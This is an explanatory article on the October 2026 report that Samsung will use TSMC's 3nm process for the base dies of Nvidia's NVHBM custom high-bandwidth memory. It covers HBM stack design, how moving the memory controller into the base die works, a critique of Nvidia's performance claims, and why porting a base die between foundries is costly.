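# Why Samsung turned to TSMC for Nvidia's HBM base dies

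## What was reported in October 2026, and what a base die is

On 18 October 2026 the South Korean newspaper Seoul Economic Daily reported that Samsung Electronics will use a manufacturing process from its Taiwanese rival TSMC to make the base dies for Nvidia's next custom memory. A base die is the chip at the bottom of a stack of memory chips, and Samsung already makes base dies in its own factories. Reuters' *Samsung to use TSMC technology for Nvidia's next-generation memory chips* (2026) relayed the story in English the same day, including the newspaper's statement that Samsung had never before worked with TSMC on manufacturing this kind of memory.

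High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a vertical stack of DRAM chips that sits right beside a processor. DRAM is the type of chip that serves as working memory in laptops and servers. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron Technology in the United States make most of the world's HBM. Their largest customer is Nvidia, the American company whose processors run much of the world's AI. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) expected Nvidia to still account for most HBM demand in 2027.

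AI processors depend on HBM because they spend so much of their time reading from memory. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), a processor running a language model reads the model's weights and stored intermediate results for the text so far. Patel and colleagues say that memory speed limits this work much more than calculation speed does. They report that Nvidia's GB200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and can read it at 8 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading the full memory once takes about 24 milliseconds, however fast the processor calculates.

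### The stack from the bottom up

The base die is the logic chip at the bottom of the stack. Its circuits switch and route signals and do not store the user's data. The core dies on top of it are DRAM chips, each of which stores data as electric charge in billions of tiny capacitors. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second, which is called refresh. The stacks that Patel and colleagues describe have 8 or 12 core dies, or 9 or 13 layers including the base die.

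Through-silicon vias connect the dies vertically. To make one, the manufacturer etches a hole through the silicon and fills it with metal. Small metal bumps then join it to the die above or below. Vias carry both power and signals, and every die except the topmost needs them. They also take up space that could have stored data. According to Patel and colleagues, an ordinary SK Hynix DDR4 chip stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while the company's HBM3 stores 0.16.

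Stacking also adds cost, since one bad joint can ruin the whole stack. In a simple model from the same analysis, each bond succeeds independently with probability *x*, so a stack with *n* bonds succeeds with probability *x* to the power *n*. At 99 per cent per bond, about 92 per cent of stacks with eight bonds work, and about 89 per cent of those with twelve. Real losses don't follow this formula exactly, because small misalignments add up from layer to layer. An undetected defect in the base die can likewise waste a dozen good DRAM chips, so the company that assembles the stack cares about the quality of the base dies it receives.

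The finished stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, a thin layer, often of silicon, with very fine wiring, instead of plugging into a circuit board like an ordinary memory module. An HBM3E stack, from the previous generation, needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, and a circuit board or normal chip package can't fit them closely enough together. TSMC's CoWoS packaging uses this side-by-side arrangement. The wires have to be short to save time and energy, so the stacks must be placed directly along the processor's edge. Patel and colleagues count only two of the four edges as available for memory, because the other two serve the processor's remaining connections. With so little room, makers add capacity by making the stacks taller.

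A single read request shows what the base die does in standard HBM, the kind that follows the common specification of the industry body JEDEC:

1. The memory controller, a circuit in the processor, decides which part of the memory to read and when.
2. The processor's PHY, the physical interface circuit that sends and receives the electrical signals, puts the command on the interposer's wires.
3. A matching PHY in the base die picks the command up, and the base die passes it through the vias to the right core die.
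4. The data comes down through the vias and returns to the processor by the same route.

The base die also contains circuits for testing the core dies after stacking and for replacing failed cells with spares. The processor's memory controller, not the base die, schedules reads, writes and refreshes. This arrangement lets a compliant processor work with a stack from any of the three makers. NVHBM, the custom memory that Nvidia announced in August 2026, instead puts Nvidia's own memory controller in the base die.

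### Where the bandwidth comes from

The bandwidth of a stack follows from two numbers, the width of its interface and the speed of each data connection, or pin:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = interface width in bits × data rate per pin in gigabits per second ÷ 8

HBM4, the generation on sale in 2026, has an interface 2,048 bits wide. At 8 gigabits per second per pin, one stack can transfer 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second, or about 2 terabytes per second. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes.

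An ordinary DDR5 memory module with 64 data pins, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second, delivers 51.2 gigabytes per second, a fortieth as much. Almost all of the difference comes from width, since the HBM4 interface in this example has 32 times as many data pins, each only a quarter faster. Patel and colleagues likewise credit HBM's bandwidth to its wide data path and call its signalling speeds mediocre.

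The base die has to drive all of those connections. HBM4 doubled the interface width from HBM3E's 1,024 bits, so the base die must send and receive twice as many data signals without using too much power or getting too hot. This is one reason the choice of manufacturing process for the base die has become a commercial question.

### Memory makers, foundries and Samsung

A memory maker designs chips, makes them in its own factories and sells them as largely interchangeable goods. A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed. TSMC is the largest foundry. Nvidia owns no chip factories and relies on foundries to make its processors.

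The two kinds of business also use different processes, or recipes for making transistors and wiring on a silicon wafer. A DRAM process is designed to pack in as many capacitors as possible at low cost, and it can use slower transistors and few layers of wiring. A logic process, the kind leading foundries offer, produces fast, power-efficient transistors with many layers of wiring above them. Foundries label successive generations of logic processes 4nm, 3nm, 2nm and so on, but these labels don't measure any part of the chip.

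Memory makers could produce base dies on their DRAM lines up to HBM3E, but that changed with HBM4. 권 (2026) explained in *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*, on the Korean news site iNews24, that base dies had taken on more functions and that makers moved to foundry processes for better performance and power efficiency. Digital Today, another Korean outlet, called the change unavoidable but added that some of Samsung's competitors still used a DRAM process.

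SK Hynix has no advanced logic process of its own, so it agreed in 2024 to develop HBM4 with TSMC and uses a TSMC process for the base die. Samsung did not need a partner, because it both makes memory and runs a foundry. According to Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, Samsung's memory division produces the core dies, its foundry division produces the base dies, and a third unit packages them together. Samsung announced in February 2026 that it had started mass production and shipment of HBM4 with a base die made on a 4nm foundry process (The Korea Times, *Samsung Electronics begins HBM4 shipping for 1st time*, 2026).

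Samsung has made this combination a selling point. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Plants the HBM4 Flag First... World’s First Mass Shipments to Nvidia*, Samsung argues that it can adjust the foundry process and the HBM design to each other, shorten production times and rely less on outside suppliers. A TSMC base die would replace a part that Samsung already makes with one from its strongest foundry competitor, whereas for SK Hynix it continues an existing partnership.

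### The claims in the report

Citing industry sources, the Seoul Economic Daily reported that Nvidia had asked Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to use TSMC's process for the base dies of NVHBM and sixth-generation DRAM technology for the core dies. Reuters specifies 3nm for Samsung's base dies but mentions only "TSMC's process" when describing the request to all three suppliers. A fuller account on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, by 黃 (2026), in *輝達一聲令下！三星破天荒首度當台積電客戶 3奈米製程成關鍵*, gives 3nm for all three. Also on Newtalk, 張 (2026), in *破天荒！韓媒：三星應輝達要求 下一代HBM基礎晶粒採用台積電3奈米製程*, relays the newspaper's explanation that Nvidia made the request because base dies from different makers might perform differently even if they share one design.

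The industry numbers DRAM processes and HBM products separately, so "sixth generation" can refer to either. In the October report it refers to the DRAM process, which 張 identifies as 1c, the sixth generation of what the industry calls 10-nanometre-class DRAM. In articles about HBM products it usually means HBM4, as it does in 권's piece. NVHBM builds on HBM4E, the seventh generation of HBM, so the request is for a seventh-generation HBM product that uses sixth-generation DRAM.

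The table compares NVHBM with the HBM4 that Samsung and SK Hynix sell. The entry for SK Hynix's base die comes from a Chosun Daily report that the market research firm TrendForce summarised.

| Product | HBM generation | DRAM process of the core dies | Process of the base die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung HBM4 | Sixth | 1c (sixth generation) | Samsung 4nm |
| SK Hynix HBM4 | Sixth | 1b (fifth generation) | TSMC 12nm, reportedly |
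| NVHBM | Seventh (HBM4E) | 1c, reportedly | TSMC 3nm, reportedly |

Samsung already has one half of the reported combination, 1c DRAM, in production for its HBM4. To meet Nvidia's request, it would have to change the base die.

According to the newspaper, Samsung accepted Nvidia's requirements after an internal review. The relayed accounts do not describe what the review compared, whether Samsung first offered its own process, or what it might have lost by refusing. None of the accounts reports that Samsung has taken the later steps of signing a contract or passing qualification, the testing a customer uses to approve a part before placing volume orders.

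The reported change covers only NVHBM. The newspaper reported that Samsung plans to keep making base dies in-house for standard HBM and for other customers' custom HBM. If that is right, Samsung would run two supply chains, with its own foundry making base dies for most products and TSMC making them for Nvidia's.

The newspaper quoted an unnamed source as saying that, even for NVHBM, Samsung is assessing whether its own foundry could make the base dies if demand exceeds TSMC's capacity. Reuters likewise ties the assessment to a shortage at TSMC. 張 goes a little further and writes that Samsung has not ruled out using its own factories to develop and produce NVHBM. 黃 names the process under consideration, Samsung's 2nm. In every version Samsung is only considering the option, which does not indicate that Nvidia would accept a base die from a second foundry.

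### How far the evidence goes

Many outlets carried the story, but their reports all trace back to one newspaper and its unnamed industry sources, so they count as one piece of evidence about what Samsung has decided. Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026) reprints the Reuters text, and the two Newtalk articles retell the Korean report and include more of its details.

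The Reuters text contains no comment from Samsung, Nvidia or TSMC on the report. Its only company statement is Nvidia's description of NVHBM as standardising the implementation across several memory suppliers. Nvidia's product and its general aim are therefore on the record, but the request for TSMC's process, the request for 1c DRAM and Samsung's acceptance are not. Samsung's plan to keep other HBM in-house is also only the newspaper's account.

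Samsung held its third-quarter earnings call eleven days later. *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026) summarizes the call and covers HBM at length. Samsung told investors that it had sold its entire 2027 supply and that its 4nm HBM4 base die was doing well in production. The summary mentions neither TSMC nor NVHBM. This omission is weak evidence either way, because chipmakers seldom discuss a single customer's sourcing in public, and Samsung was promoting its own base dies and had no reason to bring up a competitor's.

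A promotion at Samsung in November is equally ambiguous, because the company would need logic design expertise whether its own foundry or TSMC manufactured the dies. 이 (2026), in *삼성, HBM값 하락 대비 고심...'커스텀 설계'로 수익성 방어키로*, reported on 25 November that Samsung had promoted to vice president a logic design specialist who led development of its next custom HBM. The article presents the promotion as part of a strategy to compete on customer-specific design and foundry work as well as on production and yield, the share of chips that work.

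Earlier reporting makes the October report more credible. On 16 September 권 wrote, citing the industry, that Samsung was keeping TSMC's process as an option for custom base dies, alongside its own foundry. If a customer's design called for it, TSMC would make the base die and Samsung would combine it with its own DRAM. 권 added that Samsung did not then have a settled contract with any particular customer to use TSMC's process. The same day, *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, referred to a report that Samsung was pairing its own foundry with TSMC.

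The September and October accounts are consistent with two stages of one decision. In the September accounts, Samsung might choose between its own foundry and TSMC's for each customer. By the October accounts, it had accepted TSMC as the required source for NVHBM, with its own foundry as a possible reserve. The agreement between the accounts is some evidence that they are right, but they may all rely on the same small circle of people in the industry.

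The strongest on-the-record support comes from a 2024 earnings call, in which Kim Jae-june, an executive vice president at Samsung, said the company was preparing custom HBM with several clients. Kim said Samsung would choose the foundry for the base die flexibly, "regardless of it being internal or external". *Foundry woes push Samsung to weigh once-unthinkable collaboration with TSMC* took the remark as a retreat from Samsung's strategy of offering memory, manufacturing and packaging as one service. Kim did not name TSMC in that sentence or commit the company to anything, but the remark shows that Samsung had publicly accepted, in principle, using an outside foundry for the base die about two years before the newspaper reported a specific case.

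The other two suppliers' ties to TSMC also make the reported request believable. Micron has confirmed that TSMC will manufacture its next-generation base die, according to Hsiao, and SK Hynix already works with TSMC. The Chosun Daily had earlier reported that SK Hynix would pair a TSMC 3nm base die with 1c DRAM for HBM4E, as TrendForce relayed, and Nvidia reportedly now wants that combination from all three suppliers. A customer that wanted one process from all three would most easily pick the foundry that two of them were already using. This doesn't prove that Samsung agreed, but Samsung's part is the one new claim in the report, and the rest of the arrangement was largely in place before October.

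### What the reports leave open

The reports do not identify who will order the base-die wafers from TSMC or who will pay for them. Samsung could buy the dies, stack its DRAM on them and charge Nvidia for the whole. Samsung would then be TSMC's direct customer and would bear the cost of any dies lost in assembly, unless the contract provided otherwise. Alternatively, Nvidia could order the dies and supply them to each memory maker, and Samsung would sell Nvidia the DRAM and assembly. The headline of 黃's article calls Samsung a first-time TSMC customer, but the claims in the body of the article are consistent with either arrangement.

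Prices, volumes and the split of orders among the three memory makers are also missing. 黃 notes that the production schedule and order sizes are still unconfirmed. The nearest public date is for HBM4E, the generation NVHBM builds on. Samsung said in its October call it would begin mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and increase output in the second half, but 권's summary of the call gives no separate date for NVHBM.

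## How NVHBM moves the memory controller into the base die

Nvidia announced NVHBM on 26 August 2026 as an addition to NVLink Fusion, its programme for connecting AI accelerators designed by other companies to Nvidia hardware. Nvidia calls these accelerators XPUs and says that moving the memory controller into the base die frees space on them. Weng (2026), in the DIGITIMES analysis *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, classes NVHBM as an extension of existing custom HBM, not a new type of memory.

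### One read request by two routes

In standard HBM4E, the processor's memory controller manages each step of DRAM access. Each core die contains many banks, grids of memory cells arranged in rows and columns. To read from a bank, the controller closes any open row, opens the row that holds the data, and then reads the columns it needs. It must wait a minimum time between these commands, so it accesses other banks in the meantime to keep the data wires in use.

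*Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026), a simulation study from the University of California, Riverside, divides the memory controller's work among five parts. A front end converts an address into a channel, bank, row and column. Queues hold the waiting requests, and a scheduler picks the next command. A maintenance engine handles refresh, and error-correction logic checks the data. In standard HBM all five are on the processor, so every command to open a row, read a column or refresh a bank crosses the interposer through the wide JEDEC interface.

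Nvidia has not published the protocol of its own link. In the study's version with the whole controller in the base die, a read works like this:

1. The processor sends a short message containing the address it wants to read. It needs only a thin adapter to do so.
2. A die-to-die PHY transmits the message over a narrow, fast link to a matching PHY in the base die.
3. The controller in the base die works out the bank, row and column, puts the request in its queue, and issues the row and column commands when the bank is ready.
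4. The commands travel up through the vias to the core die, and the data comes back down.
5. The controller checks the data for errors and returns it to the processor over the same link.

*StreamDQ*, by SK Hynix researchers (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), describes the same sequence of parts in custom HBM. A request goes through a die-to-die PHY, a memory controller and the vias before it reaches the DRAM.

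The link can be narrower because it no longer has to work with every maker's products. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes standard HBM as a compromise between the company that supplies the stack and the one that supplies the processor. JEDEC standardises the connection between them, but the resulting interface is very wide and slow. If one company designs both ends, it can use fewer wires and run each one faster.

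Yogananda and Li replace 2,048 data wires running at 8 gigabits per second with 1,024 running at 32, 512 in each direction. Each direction can then carry 512 × 32 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second, the full bandwidth of the HBM4 stack in their model. Nvidia says only that its interface is narrower, so NVHBM may use a different number of wires and run them at a different speed.

### What the processor gains and loses

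The main gain is space, especially along the processor's edge. SemiAccurate's *What Is Marvell's Custom HBM?* (2024) notes that every additional stack also needs its own controller on the processor. The standard interface has also been growing. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* cites figures from GUC, a Taiwanese chip design company, that put the PHY area at 15 square millimetres in HBM4, up from 11 in HBM3E.

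In Yogananda and Li's model, moving the whole controller and replacing the interface frees 61 per cent of the processor edge that each stack occupies and saves 16.85 square millimetres of processor area per stack. Nvidia's announcement emphasises the controller, but in the model the private link's smaller PHY accounts for 15.07 square millimetres of the area saved, or about nine-tenths. Moving the controller's logic and storage saves only 1.79 square millimetres.

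Each read takes slightly longer because the request and the data both have to cross the new link. In the model, a link that takes 10 nanoseconds each way adds 20 to 23 nanoseconds to a read when the memory is otherwise idle. This delay need not reduce bandwidth if enough requests are in progress at once. Bandwidth stayed within about half a per cent of what the same link delivered with the scheduler on the processor. With a link that takes 40 nanoseconds each way, the controller ran out of room for waiting requests, and bandwidth on sequential reads fell to between 84 and 93 per cent of the standard design's.

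None of this increases the bandwidth of the stack. The DRAM and vias are the same in all the study's designs, and they limit how much data can reach the base die. The 30 per cent more bandwidth that Nvidia claims must therefore come from something besides the controller's position, such as running the DRAM and vias faster than the standard specifies. Nvidia attributes the gain in general terms to higher HBM speeds.

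A processor designer that uses NVHBM also gives up some independence. With standard HBM, the designer can write its own scheduler and tune it to its chip, whereas NVHBM comes with Nvidia's controller in the base die. According to Counterpoint Research, Nvidia designs that die and the memory makers build it to order.

### Heat and circuits in the base die

Most of the circuitry removed from the processor moves to the base die. Yogananda and Li add 7.06 square millimetres of circuits to the base die. The new link's PHY occupies 4.93 of these, and the controller and its storage take up most of the remaining 2.13. They do not subtract the area of the old wide PHY, which the base die no longer needs, so the net increase is smaller than 7.06, and the base die may even have space left over.

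Heat is a harder problem because the base die sits under a stack of DRAM dies. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) identifies the inner DRAM dies as especially hard to cool, since they have other dies above and below them and the neighbouring processor can add heat. DRAM cells lose their charge faster when they are hot, so the HBM4 standard requires more frequent refresh at high temperatures, which leaves less time for reading and writing. Heat may also shorten the life of the memory. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the most common cause of GPU failures in data from large cloud companies.

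Whether moving the controller makes the stack hotter depends mostly on how much energy the link uses per bit. Yogananda and Li simulated a 16-high stack whose hottest DRAM die was at 85°C under standard control. At 0.6 picojoules per bit (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), the base die consumed 1.94 watts more and the hottest die reached 89.5°C. At 0.3 picojoules, the base die consumed 0.96 watts less than under standard control, and the hottest die fell to 82.8°C. The two designs broke even at about 0.4 picojoules. All of these temperatures are below the 95°C operating limit, but they depend on assumed cooling and are not measurements of NVHBM.

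A logic process can help here because its transistors switch at lower voltages. SemiAnalysis' *ISSCC 2026 NVIDIA and Broadcom CPO* reports that Samsung cut the interface voltage from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 volts in HBM4 when it moved the base die to its own 4nm logic process. TSMC's *A Shared Commitment to Energy-Efficient AI* puts the efficiency gain from logic processes at 1.5 to 2 times. It lists N12, a 12nm-class process, for HBM4 base dies and N3P, a 3nm process, for custom HBM4E.

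A TrendForce analyst quoted in *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM?* (郑, 2026) sees customised base dies as the next step after the 12nm and 4nm ones in HBM4. In the same article, published on 19 October, Samsung declined to comment on the reported TSMC requirement.

These sources make a good case for a logic process, but a weaker one for 3nm in particular. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's efficiency figure compares its base dies with older ones made on DRAM processes, not with Samsung's 4nm base die. Tom's Hardware gives 0.75 volts for N3P, the same figure SemiAnalysis gives for Samsung's 4nm part. Lack of space doesn't settle the choice of 3nm either, since the controller in Yogananda and Li's study occupies about 2 square millimetres even on a 14nm process.

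The link gives a better reason for a more advanced process. At 0.6 picojoules per bit, it uses 92 per cent of the power that the link and controller draw together, so the efficiency of those few square millimetres largely determines how hot the base die gets. Nvidia's controller may also be bigger and faster than the one in the study, which models HBM4 at 8 gigabits per second per pin rather than HBM4E.

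A company could also use the space for functions other than memory control. Jeong and colleagues propose base-die circuits that expand compressed model weights as the processor reads them. Each block would take 0.127 square millimetres and 0.355 watts on a 12nm process. A stack would need one block for every independent section of the memory interface, so the power would add up quickly. A more efficient process would leave room for more such functions. Nvidia has not announced any for NVHBM.

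### Nvidia's performance claims

Nvidia claims that NVHBM offers up to 30 per cent more bandwidth per stack and 15 per cent lower HBM power than standard HBM4E. In a technical post, Nvidia adds that the PHY and its supporting circuits occupy up to 67 per cent less area than with HBM4E.

The post puts the resulting gain in compute die area at 25 per cent in a table and a later passage, matching the announcement, but at up to 30 per cent in the text about area savings. The figures may refer to different layouts, but the post does not explain the difference.

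To enlarge the compute area by 25 per cent, the PHY and supporting circuits must originally take up about 27 per cent of the processor die. A 30 per cent gain requires about 31 per cent. These estimates count everything else on the die as compute area, so if the interface circuits take up a share *f*, shrinking them by 67 per cent enlarges the compute area by 0.67*f* ÷ (1 − *f*). An accelerator with many stacks around a small die might devote that much space to its memory interface, but one with few stacks around a large die would gain less.

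The 67 per cent figure looks plausible. Yogananda and Li's new PHY occupies 4.93 square millimetres on the processor, which is 67 per cent less than the 15 square millimetres GUC gives for an HBM4 PHY and 75 per cent less than the study's own estimate of 20. The exact match with Nvidia's number is probably a coincidence, because the study covers a different generation and link. Still, the study shows that a private link can save that much area without unusual technology.

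Nvidia's other headline result is a 30 per cent improvement in overall performance per XPU, which it attributes to the combined gains in bandwidth, area and power. This improvement is no larger than the claimed increase in bandwidth, which would produce all of it if reading memory were the only bottleneck. In that case, extra compute area would add nothing. Nvidia does not name a model or workload in the post, so a customer cannot tell how much its own chip would improve.

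### The 15,000 extra XPUs

Nvidia also claims that the power saving makes room for up to 15,000 additional XPUs in a 1-gigawatt data centre, if each XPU uses 2,000 watts. The arithmetic is as follows:

- 1,000,000,000 W ÷ 2,000 W = 500,000 XPUs without the saving
- 1,000,000,000 W ÷ 515,000 XPUs ≈ 1,942 W for each XPU with it
- 2,000 W − 1,942 W ≈ 58 W saved per XPU
- 58 W ÷ 0.15 ≈ 390 W of HBM power per XPU before the saving

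The last number is reasonable. Wccftech's *Next-Gen HBM Architecture Detailed* gives a research estimate of 75 watts for an HBM4 stack, so 390 watts corresponds to about five stacks. An XPU with eight such stacks would use 600 watts for memory and save 90, making room for about 23,500 additional XPUs instead of 15,000.

The calculation assigns the entire gigawatt to XPUs and ignores cooling, networking, other processors and power conversion losses. If, for example, only 70 per cent of the site's power reached the XPUs, the site could run 350,000 of them before the saving and about 10,500 more after it. The increase is 3 per cent in both cases, so the percentage is a better measure of the benefit than the absolute number.

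### Counterpoint's objections and Marvell's earlier design

Counterpoint Research published the most detailed criticism of these figures on 31 August, five days after the announcement. It objected that Nvidia had compared bandwidth, area and performance with HBM4E, which was not yet shipping, and had not disclosed a baseline. The 67 per cent reduction in PHY area was the only claim Counterpoint accepted as following from something it could check, the number of pins.

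In August, HBM4E existed only as samples. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*, Samsung shipped its first samples in late May 2026, SK Hynix moved its own forward to around June, and the industry expected volume shipments in 2027. Nvidia could therefore have tested against real parts, but outsiders can't tell which ones or at what speed.

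Most of NVHBM's 30 per cent bandwidth gain could disappear, depending on which baseline Nvidia used. Tom's Hardware gives speeds of up to 12.8 gigabits per second per pin for the coming HBM generations. With a 2,048-bit interface, that is about 3.3 terabytes per second per stack, and a 30 per cent gain would raise it to 4.3. But SK Hynix has previewed an HBM4E stack with 4 terabytes per second, according to a Wccftech headline that accompanies Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026). NVHBM at 4.3 terabytes per second would be only about 7 per cent faster than that stack. If Nvidia used the SK Hynix stack as its baseline, NVHBM would reach 5.2 terabytes per second.

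Counterpoint also objects that the design is not new. In December 2024 the American chip designer Marvell (2024) announced a custom HBM architecture with a faster serial link between the processor and the base die. The base die would also take over supporting logic from the processor. Marvell claimed up to 25 per cent less silicon area, 70 per cent lower interface power and room for up to 33 per cent more HBM stacks. It named Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix as collaborators, and a Samsung executive endorsed the project in the press release. Samsung had publicly joined work on this kind of base die 20 months before Nvidia announced NVHBM.

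Marvell has disclosed more about its link than Nvidia has. Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions* (2024) describes a slide that lists 20 terabits per second for each millimetre of chip edge, compared with 5 for standard HBM, though Marvell did not specify the interface's width. ServeTheHome's *Marvell Shows Dense SRAM Custom HBM and CXL with Arm Compute* (2025) reported that at the Hot Chips conference that year, Marvell again showed much of the interface hardware moving from the compute chip to the base die.

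Marvell and Nvidia may be claiming similar power savings, at 70 and 15 per cent respectively, because Marvell counts only the interface's power while Nvidia counts all of the HBM's. Yogananda and Li put the energy of a standard interface at 0.9 picojoules per bit, or about 15 watts for a stack running at 2 terabytes per second. A 70 per cent cut would save about 10 watts, or roughly 14 per cent of a 75-watt stack's power. This estimate is rough, since the 15 watts include the processor's end of the link.

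Counterpoint argues that Nvidia adds a named customer and a standard rack that the customer's chip can fit into. It concludes that the purpose of NVHBM is commercial. Nvidia can now sell the memory subsystem, network, rack and software to companies that are building alternatives to its own processors. The engineering claims may still be right, but customers also have to consider that adopting NVHBM would make them depend more heavily on Nvidia.

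### Which products will use it

Companies currently get access to NVHBM through NVLink Fusion. NVLink is the network that connects the processors in an Nvidia rack so they work as a single system, and NVLink Fusion lets other companies build it into their own chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils NVHBM Memory To Turbocharge AI Chip Speeds By 30%* lists Amazon, Marvell, MediaTek, Fujitsu, Arm and Samsung among the companies supporting NVLink Fusion. Their support does not commit them to buying NVHBM. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, adopted NVLink Fusion days after the NVHBM announcement and will offer it to its own XPU customers, according to Counterpoint. Nvidia provided 3.5 billion dollars as part of the agreement.

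The only named NVHBM partner is Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs Trainium accelerators for the company's cloud business, AWS. Counterpoint expects Annapurna to start using NVHBM with Trainium4. In its announcement, Nvidia says that Annapurna will support NVLink Fusion starting with Trainium4 and that the two companies will work together on NVHBM, but it does not say that Trainium4 will contain NVHBM. An Annapurna vice president refers only to "future AWS infrastructure designs".

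Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. The chip should have double the memory capacity of Trainium3 and five times the bandwidth, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). A year earlier, the target was four times Trainium3's bandwidth, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). NVHBM might explain the increase, but so might faster standard HBM or more stacks. The schedule would be tight for NVHBM, because Samsung doesn't plan to start mass production of even HBM4E until the first half of 2027.

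Nvidia also intends to use the technology itself. Its announcement describes NVHBM as built on the same technology as its future GPUs, but doesn't name the first generation to use it. The most likely candidate is Feynman, due in 2028, because Mujtaba reported that Nvidia's roadmap at its 2026 GTC conference listed custom HBM for that generation. If Feynman uses NVHBM, Nvidia's own orders for this kind of base die could eventually be much larger than those of its NVLink Fusion customers.

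| Accelerator | Launch | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 2025 | Standard HBM3E |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | Standard HBM4 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027, planned | Standard HBM4E, according to the roadmap |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Second half of 2027, planned | NVHBM possible but unconfirmed |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028, planned | Custom HBM, probably related to NVHBM |

Nvidia's current products do not use NVHBM. When TechInsights took apart a B300 server for *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, it found Micron HBM3E stacks with 12 DRAM dies on a base die. Rubin uses HBM4, for which Samsung already makes its own 4nm base dies. The plan for Rubin Ultra may still change. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* reported that the memory shortage had led Nvidia to test versions with less memory and with HBM4 instead of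 HBM4E.

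## Why Nvidia would want one process from three suppliers

Nvidia reportedly made the request for consistency, because base dies of one design may perform differently when each memory maker manufactures them in its own way. 張 adds that a common process would reduce the work of validating each supplier's product separately, and 黃 says it would lower the cost of integrating the products. Nvidia has not confirmed this explanation, but it fits how engineers turn a design into a chip.

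Differences between base dies also matter more in NVHBM than in standard HBM, because the base die contains Nvidia's own controller and one end of its private link. If one supplier's version ran slower or hotter than the others, Nvidia would have to reject it or set the accelerator's specification to suit the weakest version.

### What a second foundry could reuse

A chip design starts as a logic description, written in a language such as Verilog. It specifies what the circuit does but not the transistors or wires that do it, so engineers could take the same description to any foundry. Most of the later design work applies to only one manufacturing process.

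A foundry makes a chip from a layout, a drawing of every shape on every layer. The layout has to obey the foundry's design rules, which set how narrow a wire can be, how close it can run to its neighbour and which patterns the machines can print. These rules depend on each foundry's equipment and materials, so a layout that is legal at TSMC would break many of Samsung's rules. Moving to the next process at the same foundry often requires a new layout too. One exception is TSMC's coming A13 process, whose design rules are fully compatible with those of its predecessor, A14, according to the company's *An Innovation Pioneer*.

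The transistors can differ too. TSMC's 3nm processes use FinFETs, in which the gate that switches the transistor covers three sides of a raised fin of silicon. Samsung's 2nm process, a possible backup for NVHBM, uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel. Wang (2026), in *Samsung to use 2nm process for HBM5 base die*, reported that Samsung plans to use the 2nm process for its own base dies two generations after HBM4.

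Software translates a controller's logic description into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates, and then places and wires them. Each library of cells works on only one process. At a second foundry, engineers would have to repeat these steps with a different library, and the resulting controller would differ in size, speed and power consumption.

The controller's queues and buffers use SRAM, a fast type of on-chip memory. Each foundry designs its own SRAM cells because they are among the densest structures on a chip, so the engineers would have to generate new memory blocks for the second process. If those blocks were larger or slower, the engineers might have to rearrange the surrounding circuits.

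The PHY is the hardest part to move to another process. Much of it is analogue, so it depends on exact voltages, currents and delays. Its drivers, receivers and clock circuits have to suit the noise and resistance of a particular process. Software can't reliably translate such circuits, so engineers redesign much of the PHY by hand.

Chip designers often avoid this work by licensing a PHY that another company has already built for their process. Synopsys' *Industry’s Broadest IP Portfolio for TSMC N3E Achieves First-Pass Silicon Success* describes a collection of such circuits for TSMC's N3E process, with a fast path to N3P. Both processes belong to TSMC's 3nm family, so the collection would not help a designer move to Samsung.

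Before manufacturing, engineers check that every signal arrives on time under many combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation, known as corners. The results depend on how accurately the software models the process, so foundries certify the tools for one process at a time. *Synopsys Collaborates with TSMC to Enable Advanced 2D and 3D Design Solutions* (Nenni, 2025) lists N3C, N3P, N2P and A16 as separate processes for which TSMC has certified a set of simulation tools. A second foundry's version of the base die would need its own checks and corrections.

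It would also need its own masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of them, and fixing an error found after manufacturing can mean replacing some and waiting months for new wafers. Designers therefore often try a difficult circuit, such as a PHY, on a small test chip first.

The HBM4 PHY from GUC, a Taiwanese design company, shows how long this can take on a single process. GUC sent the finished design to TSMC for manufacture on N3P in March 2025, and Tom's Hardware reported that validation with HBM4 memory samples would follow in the first quarter of 2026, ten to twelve months later. That does not include the time GUC spent designing the circuit.

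Even a working sample still has to be qualified. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* reports on another GUC test chip, a die-to-die link made on N3P and packaged with CoWoS. It ran at 32 gigabits per second per connection, the speed Yogananda and Li assumed for their private link. GUC was still qualifying it across all corners when it announced the result.

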